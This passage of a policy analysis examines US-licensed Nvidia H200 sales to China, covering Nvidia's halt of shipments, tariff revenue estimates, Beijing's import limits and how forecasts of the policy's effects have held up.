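Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China. The forecast alone is weak evidence that shipments had stopped, because Nvidia made the same assumption in August and then sold $2.4 billion of those processors there. Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is much stronger evidence.

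The timing of the halt suggests that politics in Washington played a part. Huang had resigned the week before, and BIS had issued its rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres the previous day. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), a Chinese business report, described the new management as clearly more cautious about China. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). Nvidia does not appear to have announced a restart since Huang returned as chief executive.

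The halt costs Nvidia little. Licensed Hopper sales to China were about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 per cent of revenue, or $11 billion, of which some $8.6 billion came from other products.

One of those products, the RTX Pro 5500, may become more important than the H200. It is a weaker graphics card that complies with American export rules. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. These were orders, and Beijing could still restrict the cards as it restricted the H20. But anyone who counts only H200s could miss most of the computing power that Nvidia sells to China.

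### What the government collected

Nvidia's general counsel testified that the company paid nothing on the H20. The administration does not appear to have published how much its 25 per cent tariff on the H200 has raised.

Nvidia's sales give a rough upper limit. If customs officials valued the chips at their full selling price, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be $600 million. If they valued them at half that price, it would be $300 million. Sales in the previous quarter could have added up to about $250 million. (Nvidia also owes the tariff on chips it has brought into the United States but not yet sold, and AMD's payments, if it made any, are unknown.)

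$600 million is about an hour's revenue for the federal government. A White House spokesman had spoken of "historic revenue" when defending the H20 deal. Even if companies had shipped all 879,868 licensed chips at an import value of $20,000 each, the tariff would have raised only about $4.4 billion.

The tariff casts further doubt on the Hong Kong estimate. Nvidia says the tariff applies to every H200 in the licensed programme. At $5,000 a chip, the tariff on 600,000 chips would have cost Nvidia $3 billion, more than it earned from all its licensed Hopper sales that quarter.

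### How the predictions have held up

Huang, David Sacks and Howard Lutnick predicted that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The sales have been too small to test this properly. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. They have ordered millions of its weaker cards, and sellers of H200 servers have been asking for about three times the old price. But the prediction depended on Chinese companies being free to buy the chips once Washington approved the sales. Beijing has limited the H200 mainly to training and told companies to prefer Chinese chips for other work, so Huawei has kept the customers that the sales were supposed to take from it.

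Supporters can fairly reply that years of American restrictions gave Beijing a reason to distrust Nvidia as a supplier, and that the approvals therefore came too late to show what steady sales would have done. Even if they are right about the past, this doesn't help the case for selling now, because Beijing already has that reason.

Critics warned that the H200 would greatly increase China's computing power. That has not happened either. The table again uses Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's and Nvidia's 2026 output to show how much computing power different numbers of licensed chips would add. It counts each AMD chip as an H200, which slightly understates the AMD chips' computing power.

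| Licensed chips in mainland China | Chinese total (millions of H100 equivalents) | Nvidia's output as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 26 |
| 50,000 | 0.93 | 25 |
| 200,000, the reported Chinese limit | 1.08 | 21 |
| 879,868, all those licensed by May | 1.76 | 13 |

The deliveries reported so far have hardly changed the American lead. The licences would have halved it if China had admitted every chip, so the critics were right about what the policy permitted, but they have so far been wrong about what China would accept. FDD Action warned about three million H200s, which was well above the number BIS had approved but below the 3.4 million chips that companies had requested.

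The Institute for Progress expected Beijing to let leading developers train on H200s while protecting Huawei's market elsewhere, and Beijing has done nearly that. But the institute also expected large purchases, and they have so far been smaller than it predicted. James Mulvenon, who expected the H200 decision to have a limited effect, has been closer on this point.

If Beijing sends 10,000 H200s to each of a few developers, they can train models they could not have trained before, even though the chips would barely change the comparison between US and Chinese totals. Nobody outside the companies knows yet whether this has happened.

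### Who kept the numbers down

The US and Chinese governments both restricted the sales, and either one's restrictions alone would have cut the total by about three-quarters or more. By May, BIS had approved 880,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies wanted, and Beijing's reported limit would have admitted fewer than 200,000 of those.

BIS may still have been considering applications for some of the 2.5 million unapproved chips in May, so not all of them were necessarily refused. Companies may also have asked for more chips than they needed because they expected BIS to reduce the amount. The 3.4 million requested is therefore a poor guide to how many chips China would have bought in an open market.

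Low deliveries are therefore weak evidence that the American conditions work. Most of the licensed chips were never delivered, so their buyers' promises about security and military use were not tested. Low deliveries are also weak evidence that the chips are harmless, since chips that China keeps out can do little for its armed forces. They do show that American officials cannot count on the benefits or revenue from a sale that Beijing may block.

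They are also of little use for predicting next year, because Beijing restricted imports by administrative decision and could relax the restrictions the same way, perhaps if Huawei's memory shortage worsened. Nvidia's halt stops new shipments but does not bring back the chips already in Hong Kong. If those chips are licensed for mainland buyers, Beijing could let them in without another US decision.
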